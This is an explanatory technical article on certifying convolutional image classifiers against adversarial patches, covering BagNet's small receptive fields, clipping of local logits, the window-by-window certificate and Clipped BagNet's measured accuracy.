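# Clipping Local Evidence in Convolutional Image Classifiers to Certify Robustness Against Adversarial Patches

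## How a small patch can decide an image classifier's answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign". An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of the picture that an attacker alters to make the label wrong. The attacker can choose any location for the patch and set its pixels to any values. In the physical world, the patch can be a printed sticker. One family of defences scores many small regions of an image separately, clips each score to a fixed range, then adds the scores. Limiting the scores this way lets a defender prove, for some images, that no patch of a given size can change the correct answer.

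*Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues, introduced the attack. They pasted a patch into many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and used gradient descent to adjust its pixels so that the average probability of one chosen label rose. Training on many backgrounds makes the patch work in scenes they never saw. In their demonstration, VGG16, a standard network of the time, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a sticker made for the label "toaster" to the table, VGG16 answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, inserted into images in the same way, was far less effective at producing that label, so the patch does not work simply by depicting the object.

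According to *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022), the LaVAN attack can make a classifier output any chosen label with a patch covering 2% of the image. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that patch attacks developed for convolutional networks also work on transformers, a newer architecture. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) extends patch attacks to models that combine images with text.

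A proof of robustness needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual threat model, in which the attacker chooses one square up to a stated size and puts it anywhere in the image, even over the object being classified. The attacker can set the pixels inside the square to any valid values but cannot change the pixels outside it. The attacker knows the network's weights and the defence, and any wrong label counts as a success. The defender knows the maximum size of the patch but not its position. A guarantee against squares also covers any other shape that fits inside one, since the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged, but it does not cover two patches at once.

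### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

A defence can be tested by attacking it and counting the correct answers that remain, but the count depends on the attack. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested two published defences that clean up the image before classification. Local Gradient Smoothing damps areas where neighbouring pixel values change sharply, and Digital Watermarking blanks out areas where the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Against a standard attack with a 42-pixel patch, ImageNet classifiers with these defences kept 78% and 56% accuracy. When the attack also took the clean-up step into account in computing its gradients, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. The attacker in these tests was weaker than the usual threat model allows, because it could place patches only in the corners of the image.

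A defender wants to know the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst patch content at the worst location. There are too many possible patches to try them all. Accuracy under a known attack, or empirical robustness, is an upper bound on this share because the attack may miss some damaging patches. Certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no patch of the stated size at any allowed location can change the correct prediction. Certified accuracy, which Xiang and colleagues call provable robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It holds against any future attack that uses such a patch.

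Accuracy under attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a network on German traffic signs behind PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with masks. The network answered correctly on 74.6% of attacked images, and its certified accuracy was 4.8%. After they retrained it on masked images, the figures rose to 85.7% and 60.0%. An attacker may or may not be able to fool the classifier on an image without a certificate. The 74.6% probably overstates the network's robustness, because Saxena and colleagues optimised their patches against the undefended network rather than against the defence.

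### From pixels to a sum of local scores

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input and writes out a result at every stop. The distance between stops is the stride. The output is a feature map, a coarser grid in which each location holds a list of numbers. The receptive field of a location is the region of input pixels that can affect its numbers. Its width r follows from the kernel widths k and strides s of the layers, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

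r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

A kernel of width 3 widens the receptive field by twice the product of all earlier strides, so it adds much more late in the network than early on. A kernel of width 1 does not widen the field.

Many classifiers finish in two steps. They average the last feature map over all its locations, then apply one linear layer, with weights W and constants b, that turns the averaged list into one score per class. These unnormalised scores are the logits, and the class with the highest one is the answer. Both steps are linear, so their order makes no difference. If uᵢ is the list of numbers at location i, then

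W · mean(uᵢ) + b = mean(W · uᵢ + b).

The right-hand side classifies every location separately and then averages the results. Each term W · uᵢ + b is a set of local logits, one unnormalised score per class, computed from one location alone. The local scores for a single class are that class's evidence, and the step that combines them is the aggregation. A mean and a sum give the same ranking, since the mean only divides every class's total by the same number. Rewriting the equation this way shows how much each part of the image contributed to the network's answers without changing them. It works only because no nonlinear layer comes between the averaging and the final scores.

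### ResNet-50 under a patch

Xiang and colleagues used this decomposition to find out why patches work so well. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, using 5,000 images from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. They also used the full validation sets of ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images 32 pixels wide. The patch covered 3% of the pixels, about a 39-pixel square on a 224×224 image. For each image, they tried five random patch positions, ran 500 optimisation steps at each, and kept the most damaging result.

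| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, attacked images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong final answers, attacked images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the patch made an additional 24.5% of the local predictions wrong, and almost every final answer was wrong. That gap is partly because most local predictions were already wrong before the attack. The effect is clearer on ImageNette, where the network misclassified 99.1% of the attacked images even though 43.6% of the locations still favoured the correct class.

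The patch changed so many locations, even though 97% of the pixels were untouched, because ResNet-50 has a large receptive field. Each location's field is 483 by 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so it includes the patch wherever the patch is placed. Not all locations flip, because each depends far more on the pixels near the centre of its field than on those near the edge.

The patch's reach does not explain why the locations that stayed correct were outweighed, so Xiang and colleagues plotted the local logits above 20 in the attacked images, for both the true class and the class the attack produced. The patch tended to create extremely large logits for the wrong class. Averaging does not protect against this, because a single value can shift the average by any amount if it is large enough.

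So the patch reaches too many locations, and a single location can contribute too much. Capping ResNet-50's local scores would not by itself give a useful guarantee, because a proof would have to assume the attacker can change the score at every location on the map. Shrinking the receptive fields alone would confine the patch to a few locations, but the patch could still make the scores there enormous.

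### BagNet and the affected window

Most of these defences confine the patch using BagNet, a network introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed it so that people could trace a classifier's decisions to particular parts of the image, not for security. They started from ResNet-50, replaced most of its 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, and changed a few strides. BagNet's receptive field is 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on how many of the larger kernels remain. By the formula above, one extra 3 by 3 kernel at a point where the earlier strides multiply to 8 adds 16 pixels, which is the difference between BagNet-17 and BagNet-33.

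BagNet then averages its local logits regardless of where they came from. Five disconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. It recognizes a tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. A proof of robustness depends on widely separated parts of the image contributing independently, so that a change in one corner cannot alter the evidence from another.

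The surprise in the title was how little this reduced accuracy. When an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the five highest scores, BagNet-33 reached 87.6% on ImageNet and BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. The loss is clear when only the top answer counts. Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) of 56.5% for BagNet on ImageNet, against 76.1% for ResNet-50. Any defence built on BagNet starts from this lower accuracy. BagNet is also slower because it shrinks the image less as it passes through the layers. Brendel and Bethge measured around 155 images per second, against 570 for ResNet-50.

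With small receptive fields the number of locations a patch can touch becomes a matter of counting. Take one dimension first. Let the patch be p pixels wide and the receptive fields r pixels wide, with starting points s pixels apart. A field overlaps the patch if it starts no later than the patch's last pixel and no earlier than r − 1 pixels before its first. That leaves a run of p + r − 1 possible starting positions, and since actual fields start only at every s-th pixel, at most

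w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

of them fall in the run, where the brackets mean rounding up. In two dimensions the patch touches a block of at most w by w locations. This block is the affected window, and k = w² is the number of locations in it.

BagNet has s = 8. A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image. For BagNet-17, the patch can affect a window (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 locations wide, or 36 of the map's 676 locations. The window is 64/8 = 8 locations wide for BagNet-33 and 40/8 = 5 for BagNet-9. The table lists these window widths alongside the clean accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured, with the CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 192 pixels.

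| Network | Locations a 32-pixel patch can touch (224-pixel image) | Clean accuracy, ImageNette | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | all 49 | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 64 of 576 (11%) | 97.2% | 91.3% |
| BagNet-17 | 36 of 676 (5%) | 95.9% | 85.4% |
| BagNet-9 | 25 of 729 (3%) | 92.5% | 76.4% |

Smaller receptive fields reduce the number of local features a patch can corrupt, but they also lower the classifier's accuracy because each feature draws on less of the image. Accuracy drops most on CIFAR-10, and Xiang and colleagues attribute this to its tiny images, in which a small piece often contains too little for even a person to recognise.

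A patch that affects only 5% of the locations can still change the answer if the classifier uses a plain sum of local scores. Suppose each of the 640 locations outside BagNet-17's affected window favours the correct class over some rival by one point. The rival wins if each of the 36 locations inside the window favours it by 18. BagNet does not seem to need scores of that size to classify well. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every local logit of BagNet-33 with a one or a zero, depending on whether it passed a threshold, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original for some thresholds. However, nothing in the architecture or in ordinary training limits how large a local score can be. The affected window limits how many scores the attacker controls but not their total, so BagNet alone cannot certify robustness against patches.

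## How capping local evidence yields a guarantee

Clipping limits each local score, which BagNet does not do. Before adding up the local scores, the classifier raises any score below a lower bound l to l and reduces any score above an upper bound h to h. Scores between these two clip bounds stay the same. The classifier clips the scores for every image, whether or not it has been attacked.

### Deriving the certificate

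Let sᵢ(c) be the clipped score of class c at location i, y the true class, and j a rival class. The true class's lead at location i is dᵢ = sᵢ(y) − sᵢ(j), and the margin of y over j is the sum of dᵢ over all locations.

Suppose a patch touches the k locations in a window W. The receptive fields of all the other locations miss the patch, so their scores are exactly what they were on the clean image. Inside W the proof assumes nothing about what the patch does. Whatever its pixels, the clipped score for y cannot fall below l and the clipped score for j cannot rise above h, so each dᵢ in the window is at least −(h − l). After the attack the margin is therefore at least

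(sum of dᵢ over the locations outside W) − k(h − l).

The first term is the surviving margin. If it is larger than k(h − l), the true class still beats this rival. To cover every patch position and every wrong label, the certificate requires

sum of dᵢ outside W > k(h − l), for every window W and every rival j.

In the earlier BagNet-17 example, the true class led by 640 points outside the window. With a clip range 17 points wide, the patch can subtract at most 36 × 17 = 612 points, so the true class keeps its lead.

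At exact equality, the worst case is a tie, so the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks ties. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) break ties in favor of the class with the lower index, so they can certify the case of equality whenever that class is the true one.

An image that passes the test needs no separate check that its clean prediction is correct. The clean scores inside W also lie between l and h, so the clean margin is at least as large as the worst-case margin, which is positive for any image that passes.

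A deployed system does not have the true label, but it can run the test with the predicted label. If the image passes, no patch could change the prediction. This is useful even if the image already carries a patch, because the unpatched original differs from it only inside one patch-sized square. The proof therefore covers the original, and the classifier gives both images the same label.

The test needs only one run of the network, followed by one comparison for each window position and rival class. BagNet-17's map has 26 × 26 locations, so a 6 × 6 window fits in 21 × 21 = 441 positions. With 999 rival classes on ImageNet, there are about 440,000 comparisons. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) computes the window sums from a summed-area table, which stores for each location the total of everything above it and to its left.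 The sum over any rectangle can be calculated from four entries in the table.

This argument uses a rule common to many robustness proofs. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes neural networks in the proof language Lean, states as a theorem that if the lowest possible score of class y over some set of inputs is above the highest possible score of every rival, the classifier answers y on the whole set. In that theorem, the set contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount. For patches, the set contains every image that a patch touching window W can produce. The lowest total for y is its surviving score plus k·l, the highest total for j is its surviving score plus k·h, and comparing the two gives the inequality above. The comparison must be made separately for each window because the lowest total for y and the highest total for j over all windows may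 come from patches in different places, and the attacker has only one patch.

The test can also fail on images that no patch could break. It assumes that the patch drives the true class down to l and the rival up to h at all k locations at once, which may be impossible because both scores come from the same pixels and neighbouring receptive fields overlap. Metzen and Yatsura use the same argument for scores of zero or one and call their bounds "trivial". They suggest tightening them with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Their attacks suggest that tighter bounds are possible, since a patch typically flipped the scores in the middle of the affected window, but scores near the edge, where the receptive fields contain only a small part of the patch, were much harder to flip. The simple bounds, however, need no further runs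 of the network.

### A weaker test on the total margin

A simpler test uses only the total margin M on the clean image. The k locations inside a window contributed at most h − l each to M, so the surviving margin is at least M − k(h − l). This is larger than k(h − l) whenever

M > 2k(h − l), for every rival j.

The factor of 2 appears because a patch can change a location's evidence from h − l in favour of the true class to h − l against it.

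This test certifies fewer images because it ignores the location of the evidence. It assumes that the patch covers k locations that all gave the true class the greatest possible support, and often no such window exists. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of 11 local predictions, each worth one vote, in which every third one is wrong. The patch can corrupt three neighbouring votes. The eight correct votes and three wrong ones give a margin of 5, but the test on totals requires more than 2 × 3 = 6. Any three neighbours include one vote that was already wrong, so the patch can flip only two correct votes, and the right answer still wins by 6 to 5. The window-by-window test certifies this image because the votes outside any window have a margin of 4, against a requirement of 3.

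Levine and Feizi use the test on totals. Their local scores are votes of zero or one, so h − l = 1, and they require a lead of twice the number of votes the patch can affect. Metzen and Yatsura proved that the window-by-window test certifies every image that the test on totals does. Switching to it raised the certified accuracy of the same networks by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Metzen and Yatsura keep the test on totals for cases with very many non-rectangular affected regions, since the computation it requires does not grow with the number of patch positions.

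Either test can have a threshold of 2k, but for different reasons. Clipped BagNet, an early defence, squeezes each local score into the range from −1 to 1. According to Xiang and colleagues, it certifies an image when the surviving margin exceeds 2k. The 2 is the width of the clip range. In Levine and Feizi's condition, the 2 is there because the condition ignores where the votes are.

Later work on voting defences takes the patch's location into account. For a given patch region, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) divides each label's votes into "clean" votes that the patch cannot affect and "dirty" votes that it can, and bases its certificate on the clean ones. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses a finer unit than the patch region and checks combinations of labels.

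Neither derivation requires the k locations to be next to each other, so both tests extend to several patches. In the test on totals, k becomes the number of locations that all the patches together can touch. The window-by-window test must check every combination of positions, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of patches. In *DetectorGuard*, a defence for programs that locate objects in images, Xiang and Mittal (2021) count about 1,600 positions on the feature map for one 32-pixel patch on a 416-pixel image. For two such patches there are 1.4 million combinations.

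### What each bound does

Written as a comparison of two totals, the certificate shows the bounds doing separate jobs:

(surviving score of y) + k·l > (surviving score of j) + k·h.

When a classifier combines local evidence with a plain sum, the guarantee needs both a lower and an upper bound on that evidence. The lower bound limits how much a patch can subtract from the true class's score, and the upper bound limits how much it can add to a rival's. If either bound were missing, a patch could in the worst case shift one of these scores without limit, so no image could be certified, however strong its evidence.

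PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues' defence, sets l = 0 and no upper bound. Instead of an upper bound, it uses a mask that removes the most suspicious window for each class. Xiang and colleagues also ran it on ImageNette with detection turned off, so that it never applied the mask and used a plain sum with only a lower bound. BagNet-17 then labelled 95.5% of the clean images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 0%. That result follows from the infinite right-hand side and does not depend on any attack. With the mask always on, certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the pixels was 86.7%.

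One bound is enough if the attacker gains from pushing scores in only one direction. DetectorGuard, for example, protects object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture, against patches that make them miss an object. It runs an ordinary detector and also slides a small BagNet-based classifier across the feature map to build a second map of where objects appear to be. If that map shows a cluster of object evidence where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. To hide an object without triggering an alert, the attacker must therefore also lower the evidence for it on the second map. Raising the "background" score does not help, because the map keeps only the highest score among the object classes.

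Xiang and Mittal therefore clip negative local scores to zero. To find the worst case for a patch position, they set every affected score to zero and add up the rest. They tested this with 32-pixel patches on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, assuming that the ordinary detector makes no mistakes on clean images. They certified 28.6% of the objects against patches far from the object and 8.3% against patches on top of it. With PatchGuard's mask in place of clipping, the figures were 26.2% and 4.7%. They note that masking gives a looser lower bound on the remaining evidence.

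For classification, the lower bound can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Xiang and colleagues found that negative scores contribute little to correct predictions on these images, while an attacker can use them to lower the true class's score. Clipping them to zero reduced BagNet-17's clean accuracy from 95.9% to 95.5% on ImageNette and from 85.4% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10.

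### Loose and tight clipping

Multiplying every score and both bounds by the same positive number multiplies both sides of the inequality by that number, so exactly the same images pass. Adding a constant to every score and both bounds also changes nothing, since only differences enter the test. The certificate therefore depends on a ratio:

surviving margin / (h − l) > k.

Any clip range can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each location outside the window then adds at most 1 to the true class's lead, and each location inside reduces it by at most 1. If the map has n locations and the window covers k of them, the lead from outside is at most n − k, and the window can reduce it by up to k. No clipping bounds can therefore certify a prediction when the window covers half the map or more.

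Rescaling the scores but not the bounds changes which scores the clip cuts off, because the effect of the bounds depends on how they compare with the scores the network produces.

If l stays fixed and h rises past the highest score in an image, clipping from above no longer changes any score, so the surviving margin stays constant. The width h − l keeps growing, so the ratio of margin to width falls towards zero and every image eventually loses its certificate. Setting h above the highest score on clean images has no benefit. Lowering it to that score leaves every clean prediction unchanged and reduces the margin required for a certificate.

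Suppose l = 0 and h shrinks towards zero. Every positive score is eventually clipped to h and every other score to 0. Dividing by h turns these into ones and zeros, so each location casts a yes-or-no vote on each class, and a score of 30 counts the same as a score of 0.1. A location can vote for several classes or for none. Levine and Feizi's classifier uses such votes directly, counting a vote for a class when its score passes a threshold, and Metzen and Yatsura train a network whose local scores are already zero or one. A threshold other than zero corresponds to a clip range that shrinks around that value.

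### An illustration with two invented images

A made-up example with two images shows the effect of the bounds. Each image has a 10 by 10 map of locations, the patch affects a 3 by 3 window (so k = 9), and only one rival class matters. In both images, 20 locations score 30 for the true class and 0 for the rival, and the worst window for the defender lies entirely on these locations. In image A, the other 80 locations weakly favor the true class, scoring 2 for it and 1 for the rival. In image B, they weakly favor the rival, scoring 0 for the true class and 1 for the rival.

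With l = 0 and h = 100, no score in either image reaches the cap. When the patch covers nine strong locations in image A, the remaining 11 have a lead of 30 each, and the 80 weak locations have a lead of 1 each. The surviving margin is 330 + 80 = 410, which is less than the required 9 × 100 = 900, so A fails.

Lowering h to 30 changes none of the scores, but it reduces the requirement to 270, so A gets its certificate. Image B's surviving margin is 330 − 80 = 250, which is too small for a certificate even though the classifier labels the clean image correctly by a margin of 520.

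At h = 3, each strong location counts for only 3, while the weak ones keep their full scores. Image A now passes easily, with 33 + 80 = 113 against a requirement of 27. In image B, the 20 strong locations contribute 60 points to the correct class and the 80 weak ones contribute 80 to the rival, so the classifier gets the clean image wrong by 20 points.

The lower bound matters just as much. With h back at 30 and l at −30, every score in both images stays the same. But a patch could now push the true class down to −30 at nine locations, so the requirement doubles to 540 and image A can no longer be certified.

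| Clip range | Margin required | Image A: surviving margin | Image A: result | Image B: clean margin | Image B: surviving margin | Image B: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 900 | 410 | correct, not certified | 520 | 250 | correct, not certified |
| 0 to 30 | 270 | 410 | certified | 520 | 250 | correct, not certified |
| 0 to 3 | 27 | 113 | certified | −20 | −47 | wrong |
| −30 to 30 | 540 | 410 | correct, not certified | 520 | 250 | correct, not certified |

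With l = 0, no value of h certifies image B. The 11 surviving strong locations outweigh the nine captured ones by the value of two locations, which is at most 60 points, and the weak locations subtract 80. Raising l to 1 certifies the image at h = 30. The clip then raises every 0 to 1, so the 80 weak locations become ties, and the surviving margin is 11 × 29 = 319, which exceeds the required 9 × 29 = 261. The same lower bound would erase the evidence in an image that depended on many scores below 1.

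A clip range that is too wide therefore gives no guarantee, even for an image with as much evidence as A. A cap that is too low removes concentrated evidence, so many weak scores can outweigh a few strong ones. Networks with small receptive fields are prone to this second problem because, as Xiang and colleagues explain, only a few of their locations predict the right class, and those locations need large scores for the total to favor that class. On ImageNette, with l = 0, lowering h from infinity to 5 reduced BagNet-17's clean accuracy from 95.5% to 87.9%. The same change reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, whose locations each draw on the whole image, only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

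## Clipped BagNet and the accuracy that clipping costs

Clipped BagNet is an early defence that gives the local scores of a BagNet a fixed range. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, presented it at a security workshop in May 2020. According to Metzen and Yatsura, the clip is an addition to a BagNet that has already finished training. Before the network averages its local logits, it passes each logit u through the function

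tanh(0.05u − 1).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises between −1 and 1 without reaching either value. It is steepest where its input is 0 and flattens towards both ends.

| Local logit u | −20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the clip | −0.96 | −0.76 | −0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

A hard clip changes only the scores outside its bounds, while tanh changes every score. The proof still holds because it depends only on each score lying within a known range. Because tanh is increasing, it also preserves the order of the classes at each location, but it can change their order by total score.

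The −1 shifts the steepest part of the curve from a logit of 0 to a logit of 20. Raising the logit from 0 to 40 increases the clipped score by 1.52, about three quarters of the whole range. Going from 40 to 60 adds only 0.20, and a patch can add at most another 0.04, however large it makes the logit. The score at a logit of 0 is already close to the minimum, so a negative logit can lower a class's score by at most 0.24 more.

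The slope, 0.05, sets how gradually the score changes with the logit. A much steeper curve centred on 20 would turn each local score into a yes-or-no vote on whether the logit is above 20. A much flatter one would keep the range from −1 to 1 but use little of it. With a slope of 0.005 and the same centre, logits of 0 and 40 would be only 0.2 apart after clipping instead of 1.52, but a certificate would still require the same margin. The slope therefore has the same role as the height of the cap in a hard clip.

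### The 2k test

The clip range has a width of 2, so the window-by-window test certifies an image when the surviving margin exceeds 2k. Xiang and colleagues describe the test as comparing the predicted class with the runner-up. This comparison is enough if the runner-up is the class with the second-highest total outside the window, because all other classes are further behind.

For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, k is 36 and the required margin is 72. The true class must therefore lead by an average of about 0.11 at each of the other 640 locations. If the evidence is concentrated in a few places, the number of strong locations matters more than their strength. Where a rival's logit is 0, the true class can lead by at most 1.76 after clipping, however high its own logit is. So if all other locations are tied, at least 41 strong ones must lie outside the window.

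With a hard clip that starts at 0, 37 locations at the cap would be enough. The difference comes from the part of the range below −0.76, which only negative logits reach. An attacker can use all of that part, but it may help little on clean images. Raising the lower bound to −0.76 would cut the required margin from 72 to about 63, but it would also discard whatever the negative logits contribute.

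### What Clipped BagNet certifies

Xiang and colleagues measured Clipped BagNet on three datasets, using the settings from the original paper. The table compares their results with the clean accuracy of an unclipped BagNet-17. The last column shows the average lead needed from the unaffected locations, out of a possible 2, assuming the clipped network has the same receptive fields as BagNet-17.

| Dataset | Patch (share of pixels) | BagNet-17, clean | Clipped BagNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, certified | Average lead required |
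|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 13.4% | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 7.1% | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 3% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 0.16 |
| ImageNette | 1% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 74.6% | 0.08 |
| ImageNette | 2% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| ImageNette | 3% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 45.9% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 44.2% | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 9.3% | 0.16 |

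Clipping lowers clean accuracy by about one point on the ten-class datasets and seven points on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, many more wrong classes have totals close to the true class's, which probably makes it easier for clipping to change which class has the highest total.

Most of the accuracy loss comes from switching to BagNet rather than from clipping. On ImageNet, replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-17 lowers accuracy by 19.6 points, nearly three times as much as clipping does. On CIFAR-10, the change of network lowers accuracy by 11.6 points and clipping lowers it by 1.2. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a defence that works with any classifier, likewise attributes the limited performance of earlier certified defences to their reliance on special architectures, such as those with small receptive fields.

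Certified accuracy is much lower than clean accuracy, especially on ImageNet. Against a 2% patch, Clipped BagNet certifies about one in seven of the ImageNet images it labels correctly, compared with nearly two in three on ImageNette. The window and the required margin of 72 points are the same for both datasets, so the difference must come from the margins the classifier produces. An ImageNet image can have enough local evidence to put the right class first and still fall far short of the required margin.

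Clipped BagNet certifies an even smaller share of images on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNette. It certifies 9.3% against a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10 and 45.9% against a 3% patch on ImageNette, although both patches require about the same average lead, 0.16. Xiang and colleagues enlarge the CIFAR-10 images sixfold before classifying them, so a 17-pixel receptive field covers only about 3 × 3 original pixels, and few regions that small can favour one class by much.

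On CIFAR-10, the defence that Chiang and colleagues built on interval bound propagation has lower clean accuracy than Clipped BagNet but higher certified accuracy against the 2.4% patch. In the same comparison, it labelled 47.8% of clean images correctly and certified 30.8%, more than three times as many as Clipped BagNet. Against the 0.4% patch, it certified 51.9%, with a clean accuracy of 65.8%. Clipped BagNet's high clean accuracy on this dataset therefore does not indicate high robustness.

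Part of the shortfall may come from the clip's settings. Metzen and Yatsura point out that a clip added after training has parameters that need careful tuning. The ImageNette and CIFAR-10 networks were trained further on those datasets, which can change the size of their logits, but the clip's centre stayed at 20 and its slope at 0.05. On CIFAR-10 the clip removed little clean accuracy and produced few certificates, as an overly loose clip would. Weak evidence for the correct class would also produce few certificates, so these figures are consistent with either explanation.

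Xiang and colleagues give two other reasons why their own defence, PatchGuard, certifies more than Clipped BagNet, for example 86.7% against a 2% patch on ImageNette. Clipped BagNet caps the attacker's scores but still adds them to the sum, whereas PatchGuard masks them. Clipped BagNet also uses ordinary training, which does not prepare the network for the loss of evidence that the proof assumes.

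### Clipping trained networks at different heights

To find out how much clean accuracy depends on large local logits, Xiang and colleagues clipped the local logits of four trained networks to hard bounds, without retraining. They kept the lower bound at 0 and lowered the upper bound step by step.

| Dataset | Network | No clip | 0 to ∞ | 0 to 50 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
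| ImageNette | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| ImageNette | BagNet-33 | 97.2% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| ImageNette | BagNet-17 | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| ImageNette | BagNet-9 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagNet-33 | 91.3% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagNet-17 | 85.4% | 85.2% | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
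| CIFAR-10 | BagNet-9 | 76.4% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 66.3% | 57.1% |

Removing the negative logits lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in any row. The upper bound has a much larger effect. On ImageNette, a cap of 5 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 24 of the 3,925 validation images. The same cap lowers accuracy by 3.1 points for BagNet-33, 8.0 for BagNet-17 and 18.7 for BagNet-9, whose error rate rises from 7.5% to 26.2%.

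Losses are generally larger on CIFAR-10, but there a smaller receptive field does not always mean a larger loss. At a cap of 5, BagNet-17 loses 20.9 points and BagNet-9 loses 19.3, which is about a quarter of the correct answers each network gave without clipping. Once the receptive field is down to about three original pixels, shrinking it further lowers accuracy but does not seem to make the network more sensitive to the cap.

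The tanh clip reduces clean accuracy about as much as a hard clip from 0 to 50. On ImageNette, Clipped BagNet, which uses the tanh clip, reached 94.9%, and BagNet-17 with the hard clip reached 94.7%. On CIFAR-10, they reached 84.2% and 83.2%. This similarity roughly fits the shape of the tanh curve, which rises mostly between 0 and 40. With clipping ranges this wide, BagNet-17 keeps nearly all its clean accuracy, but Clipped BagNet's certified results suggest that the range is too wide to certify many images on CIFAR-10.

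Lower caps reduce the margin required for certification. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch on ImageNette, this margin falls from 1,800 points at a cap of 50 to 540 at 15 and 180 at 5. Lower caps also shrink the margins that remain after clipping, and Xiang and colleagues report only clean accuracy for these caps, so their experiment does not show which cap would certify the most images. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, however, so no proof could certify more than 64.5% of CIFAR-10 images for BagNet-17 with a cap of 5.

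Clipping hurts ResNet-50 least, but it gives the network no certificates because a patch can touch all 49 of its locations. At a cap of 5, BagNet-33 still classifies 94.1% of ImageNette correctly, but certification against a 32-pixel patch requires an average lead of 12.5% of the clip range at the locations the patch cannot touch. The required lead is only 5.6% for BagNet-17 and 3.6% for BagNet-9, though both make more mistakes than BagNet-33 at the same cap.

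### Why small receptive fields make the cap expensive

A small receptive field often contains only grass, sky or a plain surface that could belong to many classes. Xiang and colleagues explain that networks with small receptive fields therefore rely on large logits at a few locations.

The size of the logits comes from ordinary training, which pushes the probability of the right class towards 1. That probability depends on the logits averaged over all locations. With ten classes, if the nine wrong classes have equal averaged logits, the right class needs an average lead of about 6.8 to reach a probability of 99%. This requires a lead of 8.5 at each contributing location if 80% of locations contribute and the rest are neutral, but a lead of 68 if only 10% contribute.

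Suppose a cap of 5 cuts all these leads to 5, and the remaining locations weakly favour one rival. When 10% of the locations support the right class, the rival wins if its average lead over the other 90% exceeds about 0.56. When 80% support the right class, the rival would need an average lead of 20 over the other 20%, which is impossible under the cap.

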